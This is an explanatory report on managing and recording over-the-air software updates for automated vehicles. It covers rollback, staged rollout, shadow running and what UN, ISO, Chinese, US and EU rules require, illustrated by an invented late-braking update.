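The most basic way to update a controller is to erase the old firmware and write the new version in its place. *Patchlings* (2026), which concerns small automotive controllers, warns that a power failure during this process can leave the device unusable. Some designs add a minimal recovery program that can run if the update fails. With two storage slots, the old version stays intact while the car writes the new one, and the update can proceed as follows:

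1. The car checks that it is parked and has enough storage and power to install the update and, if necessary, undo it.
2. It writes the new version to the unused slot and checks the hashes and signatures.
3. It runs quick tests. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest checking that the parts use matching data formats, that the model is fast and accurate enough, and that the map suits the region.
4. It marks the new slot as being on trial and restarts from it.
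5. The new version tests itself, for example by confirming that every camera delivers images and that the model gives the expected outputs for some stored pictures.
6. If the tests pass, the car marks the slot as good. If they fail, or no result arrives in time, the car restarts from the old slot.

The return to the earlier version must not depend on the new software, which may have frozen. *Rollback and Anti-Rollback*, Espressif's guide for its chips, describes how the start-up program does this job. If a serious error makes the device restart during the trial, the start-up program marks the new firmware as aborted and loads the previous version. If the software freezes, the restart can come from a watchdog, a hardware timer that goes off unless the software keeps resetting it.

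An ECU with two slots can return to the old version with little more than a restart. An ECU with one slot has to write the old version again, so the power reserve must cover two installations. The car also has to keep the old version at least until the trial is over, contrary to AUTOSAR's advice to delete it.

None of these tests shows how the car drives. S-317 would pass them all, because the settings file loads correctly and the model's outputs have not changed.

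When several ECUs need matching software, they must either all switch or all stay as they are. Uptane's guide suggests that a gateway ECU trigger the switch only when all the others are ready. This method is a two-phase commit, and it requires spare storage in every ECU. The gateway should store its decision before sending it, so that it can finish the switch after a power cut. The method fails if the gateway breaks down permanently or an attacker controls it. The ECUs may also restart at slightly different times, so the car should stay parked until they have all confirmed their versions.

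The guide offers simpler options for ECUs without spare storage. The car can retry the installation up to a fixed number of times, or it can report the failure and let the company decide what to do next, perhaps sending the owner to a workshop.

### What has to go back together

*Update Rollback*, a guide to the Foundries.io update service, describes how the service ties a device's operating system and applications to one version number. If either fails to install, both return to the previous version. A driving system similarly needs to restore its model, thresholds, calibration, maps and input code together. If the company had replaced P-88 with the lower-scoring model and its matching threshold of 0.50, restoring only P-88 would cause more false stops, and restoring only the old threshold would make the car brake too late.

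When a car returns to an earlier version of a compressed model, it should also restore the calibration table used to round that version's numbers. It should keep its current sensor calibration, because those values describe the cameras in that particular car, and a workshop may have replaced one since the update. If the earlier version needs the measurements in an older format, the car should convert them.

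New software may also rewrite stored maps or driver settings in a format that the old software can't read. Until the trial ends, the car can keep a copy of the old data, or the new software can keep using the old format. Online services can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and Shi point out that a change in the format of a map service may require a matching change in the car. The company therefore has to support the old format for as long as any car might return to the old software. The audit log should stay outside both slots, since restoring an old copy of it would erase the record of the update.

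The correct earlier version can differ from car to car. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a laboratory test in which two vehicle variants received different combinations of brake, climate-control and airbag firmware. Both variants then returned to their earlier firmware using separate rollback packages that the researchers had stored in advance. A fleet with many variants needs many such packages, and the company should test each one before the release.

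### When it is better not to go back

After a failure, a car can enter a safe state, an operating mode that carries no unreasonable risk, instead of returning to the earlier version. UN Regulation No. 156 accepts either response to a failed update. A safe state is the better choice if the old version has a serious security hole, the fault lies in the hardware, or the company has not yet found the cause.

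Switching off the faulty feature may also be quicker than restoring the old version. Bhattacharjee and Shi expect an update to a large fleet to take days or weeks, because cars must be parked and connected. A remote switch works within minutes, and the company could restore the old version later.

The choice is harder for emergency braking. In the invented case, the car braked late and hit the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. If the company had turned the feature off and the driver had not reacted, it would have hit them at 40 km/h. Leaving S-317 running for a few days would be better than having no automatic braking.

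A driverless car has no human driver to step in, but its operator can remove it from service. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo can suspend all or part of its service based on what it finds when monitoring its fleet. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest that a car switch to a more conservative controller when its driving model shows signs of trouble. That controller must work with the rest of the current software, so the company has to test it with every release.

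### Releasing to a few cars first

Staged release limits the number of cars that a faulty version can reach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing new software first on recorded situations that weren't used to train it, then in simulators and in a digital copy of the real system. Shadow running comes next, followed by release to a small "canary" group. The full release should wait until the company has tested its monitoring and its method for returning to an earlier version.

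*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one specialist at each of nine companies involved in automated driving. In practice, engineers often went back to earlier kinds of test as the software changed. One specialist described staggered releases with mileage targets, while another stressed how hard it was to decide how much road data was enough. Shortages of time and equipment sometimes forced teams to accept known limitations. The researchers found seven of the nine specialists through existing contacts, so the interviews may not represent the industry. The study also found that a model can behave differently after engineers convert it for the vehicle's computer, so the later tests should use the compiled file that the cars will receive.

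In shadow running, the new software logs what it would have done while the old software drives. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing this explicitly for mass-produced cars, as a way to select useful data. For example, a shadow program can flag an object that disappears between camera frames or an obstacle that the software doesn't try to avoid.

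Shadow running could have exposed the fault in S-317. A car driving with the old threshold of 0.55 would have braked for a pedestrian at 18 metres and logged that the new threshold would have delayed braking until 6 metres. The company would have learned of the problem without an injury if somebody had reviewed the log.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives some evidence that shadow running finds faults that other tests miss. In experiments with upgrades to AI agents that control physical systems, isolated tests found 60 per cent of the detected regressions, and shadow running found the other 40 per cent. Unstable retrying depended on live timing, so it appeared only in shadow running. The proportions may be quite different for cars.

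In shadow running, the old software still drives the car, so the new software's decisions have no effect on what happens next. If the new software would have steered left, the next camera image still shows the road from the old software's path, and other drivers still react to the old software's driving. Some cars therefore eventually have to drive with the new version to show the effects of its decisions.

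Uptane's guide recommends starting a rollout with vehicles reserved for testing. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo expands each release across its fleet and cities according to a plan written for that release. Waymo caps the total mileage to limit exposure to unexpected faults, and divides it between cities because conditions such as rainfall differ. It also monitors the early rollout more closely to see whether the software performs as predicted. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company applies the same readiness analysis to safety-relevant updates as to its original service. Waymo also introduces its service to new cities in stages. In Denver, it began with rides for employees only, as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

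The first group of cars to receive an update should include every important type of hardware. If 1 per cent of a large fleet has an older chip, a random group of 100 cars has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of containing no car with that chip, so the company should choose some of the cars deliberately.

### Stop conditions

Before the rollout begins, the company should decide what will halt it, because people who have spent months on a release may be tempted to explain away a bad result. Bhattacharjee and Shi propose halting the rollout automatically if a safety metric differs significantly between updated cars and the rest of the fleet.

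Suppose cars normally brake suddenly 20 times per 100,000 miles, and the company will halt a release if it produces 30 or more sudden stops in a trial of that length. If the events are independent, the rule will halt about 2 per cent of releases that leave the rate unchanged and about 96 per cent of those that double it. If the company repeats the test on ten separate batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 20 per cent, so the plan should also fix the number of checks.

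This rule would have missed the fault in S-317. The release reduced false stops by a third, so a count of sudden stops would have made it look like an improvement. The company also needed a rule for late braking, such as halting the rollout whenever a car brakes for a pedestrian much later than it would have under the old threshold.

Numerical rules should not prevent people from acting on a single serious event. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have led Waymo to block an entire deployment and to restrict one already under way.

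### How many miles a trial needs

Suppose a defect causes one event per million miles on average, and each mile carries the same small, independent risk. The chance of at least one event in *m* miles is then

P = 1 − e^(−m / 1,000,000)

The probability that a trial of 100,000 miles will detect the defect is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent.

| Trial miles | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
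| 100,000 | 10% |
| 700,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

A trial of 100,000 miles without an event can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only defects that cause more than about 30 events per million miles. A defect that causes one event per million miles could go undetected. If the company then releases the software to a million cars that each drive 30 miles a day, it can expect about 30 events on the first day. This is a strong argument for releasing the software to several intermediate groups first.

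A trial group of 1,000 cars, each driving 50 miles a day, would take 60 days to cover three million miles. If the company replaces the software every two weeks, each version gets only 700,000 trial miles, which gives a 50 per cent chance of revealing the defect. Small, frequent updates make a fault easier to trace and reverse, but they leave less time to find it. Continuous retraining shortens that time further. In an experiment with recorded road videos, Zhu and colleagues replaced the vehicle's model after about 9,000 images, or half an hour of driving at the recordings' rate of five images a second.

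One event may not be enough to identify a defect either, because the old version may have caused such events too. If the old version caused one event per million miles and the new one causes two, the company would need about 20 million miles to distinguish the two versions as reliably as in the sudden-braking example.

No trial group can drive enough miles to test for the rarest accidents. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that cars must drive 844 million miles without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence and a safety factor of two, that the failure rate is below about seven per billion miles. A trial group of 1,000 cars would need 46 years to drive that distance.

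These calculations assume a constant risk, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that this assumption may not hold when the software or the surroundings change. A summer trial will not reveal a fault that occurs only in snow, however many miles the cars drive. Similarly, a group of cars that never drives on unlit roads would not have revealed the fault in S-317.

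A company can learn faster by counting warning signs that are more common than crashes. If shadow running finds a dangerous disagreement between the old and new software once every 1,000 miles on average, driving 3,000 miles gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Staging is therefore good at catching failed installations, frequent restarts and large changes in behaviour. It is likely to miss rare faults, seasonal faults and faults triggered by a future date, which may appear in every car at once.

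### What a reversal should leave in the log

In the invented case, the company might withdraw S-317 two days after the crash. For another car in the fleet, the log should then contain entries like these:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November, 10:05 | Company | Halts S-317. Reason: late braking for pedestrians at night. Evidence: crash report and replay. Approvers: braking release manager and safety engineer. |
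| 14 November, 11:30 | Company | Release S-322 restores the contents of S-291, with the same content hash. Threshold: 0.55. Model: P-88. Security counter: 3, unchanged. |
| 15 November, 02:14 | Car | Writes S-322 to the unused slot; hash and signature match |
| 15 November, 07:20 | Car | Trial start; manifest M-205 replaces M-204 |
| 15 November, 07:21 | Car | Health checks pass; slot marked as good |

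The restored configuration needs a new manifest number even if its contents are identical to those of an earlier one, because otherwise the two periods would look the same in the log. The log should record any time-limited permission the company used and its expiry time, any stored data the car converted or discarded, and any feature the company switched off in the meantime.

An automatic return to the earlier version is easy to overlook because the car ends up with the same configuration as before. For example, a car might try a new version at 07:20, fail a health check and be running the old version again by 07:22. The log should keep the rejected version's hash, the test it failed and the times of both restarts. It should also record a failed attempt to return to the old version. AUTOSAR clarified its specification for this problem in 2022.

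The company also needs a list of which cars have returned to the earlier version and which are still running the faulty one. A cancelled update campaign can leave a fleet with a mixture of versions, so a company-wide log entry that reads "S-317 withdrawn" does not show what any particular car was running. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Vehicle Update and Configuration Management* covers cancelling a campaign and reporting on it.

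The crashed car should not receive S-322 until an investigator has copied both of its slots. Installing S-322, the reversal, would overwrite the old S-291 and leave S-317 in the unused slot, where the next update would overwrite it.

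## What the rules on vehicle software updates require

A company that kept records as complete as those in the invented case would do more than the main rules on vehicle updates require. The most influential of these rules is UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 22 January 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 parties that apply it, not including the United States or China. The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU's Official Journal publishes it as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), CELEX number 42021X0388, but only the UN's original text has legal force.

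The EU has phased the regulation in. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, it has generally covered new whole-vehicle approvals since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026 it has also covered new complete vehicles of existing types, if the manufacturer sends updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. Many older cars on the road may never have been covered.

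### What counts as an update

UNECE's definition of a software update seems broad enough to include a changed threshold. It describes an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". Settings release S-317, which raised the braking threshold from 0.55 to 0.65 in the invented case, would therefore be an update. UNECE's definition of software covers digital data as well as instructions, so the weights of a trained model also count as software.

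The wording is a little loose, though. The Spanish translation, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), could be read to mean that a new version counts as an update only if it changes configuration parameters. On that reading, the regulation would not cover a retrained model delivered with its old settings, which is very unlikely to be the intention.

Some changes may fall outside even the broad reading. A remote command that turns on a feature already in the car delivers no package and creates no new version, and the same is true of a model that learns while the car drives. The manufacturer must assess whether an update will enable a function that was off when the authority approved the vehicle, but that duty also applies only to updates, so a company could argue in good faith that turning on a feature remotely needs no entry.

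### An audit of the process

A manufacturer must have a certificate for its Software Update Management System (SUMS), the processes it uses to issue and document updates, before it can get a vehicle approved. The certificate lasts for up to three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate, but existing vehicle approvals stay valid if the certificate merely expires.

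VCA describes the assessment as an audit that involves interviews as well as documents and is very different from the approach in conventional regulations. The authority or its testing body also tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has put its documented measures into practice. These checks show whether a company has a sensible way of assessing releases, but the auditor may never look at S-317 itself, particularly if the company sends it two years after the audit.

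### What the manufacturer has to record

Paragraph 7.1.2 of the regulation lists what the manufacturer must record and store for each update. The table compares this list with what an investigator would want to know about S-317.

| What an investigator needs | What the regulation requires | What could still be missing for S-317 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact file | An "auditable register" of software versions and integrity data for each RXSWIN, before and after the update (7.1.2.3) | A secure hash, if the company used a simple checksum |
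| The old and new settings | The hardware, software and relevant parameters of approved systems, before and after (7.1.2.2) | The two threshold values, if the company did not consider them relevant |
| The cars affected | A list of target vehicles, with confirmation that the update suits their last known configuration (7.1.2.4) | Proof that a particular car installed S-317, and when it began to use it |
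| The reason | The purpose of the update and the systems it may affect (7.1.2.5) | The fault reports behind the stated purpose |
| The tests | Confirmation that the update passed verification and validation (7.1.2.5) | Any result for pedestrians at night |
| The approver | Whether the company sought approval from an approval body (7.1.2.5) | The name of the braking release manager |

The rules are a useful start, because a company that complies should be able to produce a dated statement of S-317's purpose and a description of the braking software before and after the update. The test entry is the weakest, because a bare confirmation is little more informative than the word "passed".

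The regulation requires the register to be auditable, which means an auditor must be able to examine it. It doesn't require the register to be tamper-evident, for example through chained hashes, signed entries or a copy outside the company. A manufacturer could probably comply with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. The regulation also requires the company to hold the information securely, which helps protect it from outsiders but not from the company itself.

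The integrity data may also offer weak protection against tampering, because UNECE accepts checksums as well as cryptographic hashes. A common 32-bit checksum detects accidental damage, but it has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and anyone with a little skill can alter a file without changing its checksum. If the company has a motive to swap one model for another after a crash, a register of checksums will not prove which one the car was running.

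Under the regulation, manufacturers organise most of these records by vehicle type. A manufacturer must compare each update with the last known configuration of its target vehicles, so in practice it needs some data on each car, but it has no explicit duty to keep each car's history. In the invented case, the manufacturer's files would have to list the crashed car as a target for S-317, but would not have to show that the car installed the file on 3 November at 01:12 or loaded it at 07:32. The manufacturer must be able to tell the user whether an update succeeded, though an on-screen message may leave no lasting record.

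The rules should be clearer about how long the manufacturer must keep records. The manufacturer must keep, for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, any material that it opened for inspection at the time of type approval. The paragraph that sets this period does not mention the records of updates sent after approval, such as S-317, and the list in paragraph 7.1.2 sets no period.

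Access to these records is also limited. The manufacturer must be able to give the register and the list of target vehicles to the responsible authorities or their testing bodies, for purposes such as recalls, market surveillance and periodic inspections. The regulation doesn't mention crash investigators. It is also unclear which approval authorities may see the register. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* summarises a paper in which Japan asks whether any authority except the one that granted the approval may see it. If a Dutch authority had approved a car that crashed in Osaka, Japanese officials might have to request the register through that authority.

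### An identifier that may not change

An RXSWIN is an identifier, defined by the manufacturer, for the software that matters to a vehicle's approval under one UN regulation. That regulation's number replaces the X, so R79SWIN is for steering and R152SWIN is for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. The manufacturer must protect the identifier against unauthorised changes. It must also be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port, so an investigator who has the car may be able to read it without the manufacturer's help.

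The manufacturer has to change an RXSWIN only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval. If the company retrains braking model P-88 and concludes that the new model still fits the existing approval, the R152SWIN can stay the same. An investigator who plugs into the port will then get the same reading for both models. The register should still show the difference, because it covers the software before and after each update, but the investigator has to get that evidence from the company.

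Whether an approval needs an extension depends partly on whether the old test results still cover the modified vehicle, and those tests may not include the situation that matters. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN group on emergency braking, meeting in Tokyo in November 2026, agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. Under the group's timetable, the new requirements would enter into force in September 2028. S-317 made the car brake too late on an unlit road, so a company that relied on daytime tests could honestly conclude that the approval was unaffected.

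As an alternative, the regulation lets a manufacturer leave the RXSWIN off the vehicle if it declares the relevant software versions to the approval authority and renews the declaration whenever one of them changes. This would serve an investigator better in one respect, because the authority learns of each new version even if the approval stays the same. The authority still learns of a retrained model or a new threshold only if the manufacturer gives it a new version number.

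Cars with automated lane-keeping, which have their own UN regulation, might not use an RXSWIN. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) permits a different software identification system for them.

### Protection, power and failed updates

The manufacturer must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates so as to "reasonably prevent" tampering and invalid updates. It must also protect the delivery system, including during development, and show that its methods for checking software are appropriate. The regulation does not prescribe a design or require offline keys, several signatures or separate servers. A system with as many safeguards as Uptane and one that relies on a single well-guarded key could therefore both be approved, depending largely on what the auditor considers reasonable.

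If completing an over-the-air update requires a skilled action, such as recalibrating a sensor, the update may go ahead only with a skilled person present or in control. A company record of that person's work would be valuable after a crash, but the regulation does not explicitly require one.

If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish it and to carry out a recovery if needed. If an update could make driving unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent anyone from driving the car during the update.

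None of these duties would have helped with S-317, which installed without a fault. The regulation requires that a car be able to either restore its old software or reach a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. It doesn't require this for a model that installs correctly and then drives badly, though the company might still have to repair such a model under the rules on defects and recalls.

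Manufacturers must be able to notify owners before an update. The notice covers its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long the update is expected to take, and which functions will be unavailable during installation. One notice can cover a group of similar updates. For S-317, "Reduces false braking near roadside posters" would probably satisfy the rule, but drivers would not learn from it that the car might brake 12 metres later for a pedestrian.

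### The 01 series of amendments

An April 2024 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), would have made the RXSWIN mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without it by 2028. In November 2025, the UN's World Forum for vehicle rules adopted a version called the 01 series of amendments, which updates how manufacturers must use the identifier. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 42 of the 43 parties present voted for it and none voted against. Such amendments normally take effect after a six-month period for objections, which suggests mid-2026, with transitional periods for existing approvals.

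The practical meaning of the amendments is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a paper for the UN task force on cybersecurity and software updates. Under the paper's interpretation, updates to registered vehicles require an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for the system concerned. This would give investigators more identifiers to read, but would not make any of them change more often.

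The same paper proposes deleting the duty to renew the declaration at every change of version, because manufacturers will instead declare versions under each individual regulation. This may avoid duplication in approvals, but it could make versions harder to trace, since the old declaration is the regulation's only requirement that manufacturers report every declared version to someone outside the company. Whether the new declarations serve the same purpose will depend on how often manufacturers have to renew them.

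GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) explains that each certificate shows the series of amendments because management systems may have to change as well. A reader of an old certificate can then tell which version of the rules the auditor applied.

### The dispute over other regulations

An RXSWIN refers to a particular regulation, such as the one on steering. France has been leading an effort to write the identifier into each of those regulations. The proposals would also require manufacturers to give testing bodies information on the hardware and software that influence performance. In February 2026 the carmakers' international association, OICA, doubted that the change would add much and warned of circular references between the regulations and No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). France replied that the World Forum had requested the work but had set no deadline.

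In September OICA said more than 100 regulations would need amending. It doubted that governments could repeat the effort they had just made to adapt the UN's regulations to automated vehicles. France answered that every working party had the same mandate. The working party on noise and tyres postponed the matter to its next session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026).

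GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles, is responsible for the regulations that matter most for driving software. Its proposal covers braking, steering, emergency braking, automated lane-keeping and driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) reports that GRVA considered the proposal in mid-September and asked to see the amended text again as an official document at its 27th session. The World Forum would still have to vote on it.

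GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists changes that weaken the text in one respect by removing a requirement for automated lane-keeping and driver assistance systems to comply with the 01 series or later. The changes would also extend the identifier to earlier versions of several regulations, so it could apply to more vehicles.

OICA is right to object to duplication if the World Forum could put one general rule in one place, because spending several years amending 100 texts would then be a poor use of time. But the dispute is about where the identifier applies, and neither position would reveal a retrained model when the approval stays the same. An investigator would gain more from one additional rule requiring the car to report a hash of its active software through the same diagnostic port.

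Governments also disagree about who should oversee a manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle. Germany wants the same authority to do both. A British paper warned of huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities and suggested rules for exchanging information instead. That exchange would matter after a crash, because one authority might hold the audit report and another the vehicle's approval file.

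### Draft guidance for automated driving systems

Cars that perform the whole driving task fall under newer UN rules as well. In January 2026 GRVA approved a draft global regulation for automated driving systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, and sets no single performance figure. Retraining a model makes part of the safety case out of date. The manufacturer then has to work out which of its old tests still apply, and a regulator has to decide whether to accept that judgment.

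A UN ad hoc group has begun writing guidance on managing the safety risks of updates to these systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as an "initial working draft" among documents for meetings in November 2026, so it creates no duties. A broader guidance document on the automated driving rules is further along. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the document is meant to help authorities interpret the requirements consistently, and its drafters expected to submit a refined version in September.

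Binding changes will take longer. The group responsible has asked for permission to amend the two UN texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, in at least two rounds. It expects to deliver intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. With weekly or monthly software releases, a driving model could go through dozens of versions before then.

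### What the ISO standards add

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) fill in some of the engineering detail. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

ISO 24089, published in 2023, is a standard for software update engineering and, according to VCA, the closest match to UN Regulation No. 156. It covers the company's organisation, the servers and vehicles involved, the update package and the campaign that delivers it. Covering campaigns helps with tracing because each campaign has a start, a set of recipients and a result. In March 2025 the World Forum adopted a change to its interpretation guide for the regulation that links requirements to the matching parts of ISO 24089, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). The guide is not mandatory, but it gives manufacturers and auditors a shared understanding of what evidence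 is acceptable.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's life, from analysing threats to handling weaknesses found after sale. VCA relates it mainly to UN Regulation No. 155, the companion regulation on cybersecurity, and points to the standard's clause on dividing responsibilities between manufacturers and suppliers. If a supplier trains the braking model, the contract should settle who holds the signing keys, who keeps the training records and whether an investigator can get them if the supplier goes out of business.

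ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, comes closest to addressing the problems of machine learning. It covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring in use. A company that followed it would have much of the information a good release entry needs, such as the origin of its data and the known limits of its model. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which is faster to produce and less settled than a full international standard. VCA's guidance, last updated in May 2026, links the UN regulations to the other two standards but does not mention this one.

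None of the three requires a manufacturer to keep its records in a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses. A manufacturer could follow all of them and still be the only party able to show what its records contained on the day before a crash.

### China and the United States

China has a mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and from January 2028 it will also apply to types that already had approval. Like the UN regulation, it has one set of requirements for the manufacturer's management system and another for the vehicle.

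In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on intelligent connected vehicles that tightened control of over-the-air updates. Manufacturers must file an update with the government before they send it. If the update changes technical parameters in the vehicle's market approval, the manufacturer must first get that approval changed. Updates to automated driving functions need the industry ministry's permission. A manufacturer that uses an update to remove a defect must also follow the recall rules.

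In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a company can send an update without federal approval, though states can attach conditions to permits for driverless cars. NHTSA's nonbinding cybersecurity guidance, last revised in 2022, recommends that manufacturers keep a database of the hardware and software in each assembled vehicle and a history of its version updates. These records would be closer to a configuration manifest than anything the UN regulation clearly requires.

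NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving systems. It requested comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed chapters include one on safety management systems, where a recommendation on update records could fit.

In Europe, the company would assess whether S-317's new threshold affected the car's approval. If it decided that the threshold did not, it would record the change in its own register and send the update. In China, it would file the update before sending it. In the United States, it could send S-317 the same afternoon, and NHTSA might learn of it only after the collision.

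A filing commits the company to its account before a crash, as does depositing a log's root with a regulator. But it covers only the details the company includes. If the company describes the update's purpose in a sentence and leaves out the hash of the settings file, an investigator can't match the filing to the file in the car. Filing also takes time, which matters when the update repairs dangerous behaviour, and officials who receive thousands of filings may read few of them closely.

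Europe could get most of the benefit without prior approval if it required manufacturers to deposit a signed hash of each release entry with the approval authority on the day of release. The authority would not have to read the entry or delay the update.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, contains a logging duty that might apply to machine-learning models in vehicles. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The Act generally treats safety components of regulated products as high-risk, and a model that decides when a car brakes is a safety component.

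Under Article 2(2), most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to AI safety components in products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's type-approval regulation for cars. The Act amended those laws instead. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, into account when it writes further vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it does, the Act itself doesn't require a carmaker to log anything about its braking model.

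The Commission would also have some freedom in what it carries over from the Act. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is in Article 19, which is not among the requirements that the Commission must take into account. A log of events would also be more useful for establishing what the car did than which model it was running. The Act's rules on technical documentation are closer to an update history, because they require the provider to describe the relevant changes it makes to a system over its life. If the Commission applied that requirement to each release of a driving model, the company would have to describe S-317 as a change to the braking system, even if the R152SWIN stayed the same.

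## What the rules on driving data recorders and incident reports require

A manufacturer's update files show what the company sent to its cars. To connect those files to a crash, an investigator also needs a recording from the car that gives the time of the crash, shows whether a person or the software was driving, and ideally identifies the software. Separate rules govern these recordings, and the rules differ widely in how much they help identify the software.

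### The event data recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of a vehicle's motion around a crash, along with the state of its brakes, seat belts and airbags. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the requirements for cars and vans. The EDR keeps overwriting a short buffer and saves the contents if the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag, another single-use restraint or a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, deploys. It must have room for at least three events. When a restraint or pedestrian device has deployed, the EDR locks the event so that later ones can't overwrite it.

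These triggers suit collisions between vehicles. In the invented pedestrian case, the impact at 19 km/h would slow a 1,500-kilogram car by only about 0.9 km/h if the pedestrian weighed 75 kilograms. Hard braking would slow the car by another 4.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is well below 8 km/h, so an EDR in a car without a pop-up bonnet would probably have saved no data.

The UNECE regulation on event data recorders (EDRs) does not cover the vehicle identification number, other vehicle details, location, driver information, or the date and time of the event. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 goes further to protect privacy and bars EDRs from storing the last four digits of the identification number or anything else that could identify the car or its owner.

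The missing identification number matters little while the event data recorder is still in the wrecked car, but a copied file needs other proof of its origin. The missing time is more serious, because the file doesn't show whether the crash came before or after an update. The regulation doesn't require the version of the driving software either.

A count of how often the car has been switched on could partly make up for the missing clock. UNECE defines two data elements for this count, one for the crash and one for the download of the data. Suppose the EDR recorded a count of 1,204 at the crash, and the car's update log shows that S-317, the release that raised the braking threshold, first loaded at a count of 1,180. The investigator then knows that the crash came after the change, even if the car's clock was wrong. This works only if the update log also records the count, which no rule on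 updates explicitly requires.

Governments and manufacturers disagree about how often the EDR should take readings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on data recorders chose ten readings a second over two in March 2026. Regulators wanted the higher rate to reconstruct accidents, and the industry objected to the burden. By the summer, rates for some data were still in dispute. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.1 metres at the higher one. In the invented case, the car took just over a second to go from 18 metres to 6 metres from the pedestrian, so two readings a second would show only roughly where it began to brake.

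The draft amendments to the EDR regulation also define automatic emergency braking and several driver-assistance systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Future EDRs may therefore record whether such a system was active, which would help an investigator decide whether to examine its software.

### Automated lane-keeping and the first software link

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when an automated driving system (ADS) was in control and what it did around defined events. UN Regulation No. 157 was the first to require one, in cars that can keep their lane and control their speed without constant supervision. The DSSAD makes an entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date, the time to the nearest second, and a reason where one applies.

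Regulation No. 157 also requires that the software present at each event be identifiable, either from the R157SWIN (the approval identifier for lane-keeping software) or from the relevant software versions. Of the requirements in the international rules, this one most clearly links an event on the road to specific software.

When the event data recorder (EDR) triggers, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) makes an entry with the date and time, which the EDR lacks. An investigator can match the EDR's speed and braking data to that entry and then identify the software.

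How precisely this link identifies the model depends on which identifier the manufacturer chooses. Like other RXSWINs, the R157SWIN may not change when the manufacturer retrains a model. A list of software versions would be more precise if the manufacturer gives each model and settings file its own version number. The regulation doesn't require a hash of the model.

The data must survive a crash of the severity used in standard crash tests, and an investigator must be able to retrieve them even when the main power supply has failed. The manufacturer must also protect them against manipulation, including erasure, but can choose the method. A hash chain with outside witnesses would comply, and so might an ordinary memory chip behind an access code.

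### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar content but is also open to countries without type approval, such as the United States.

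The global regulation does not bind American manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so tells the World Forum why.

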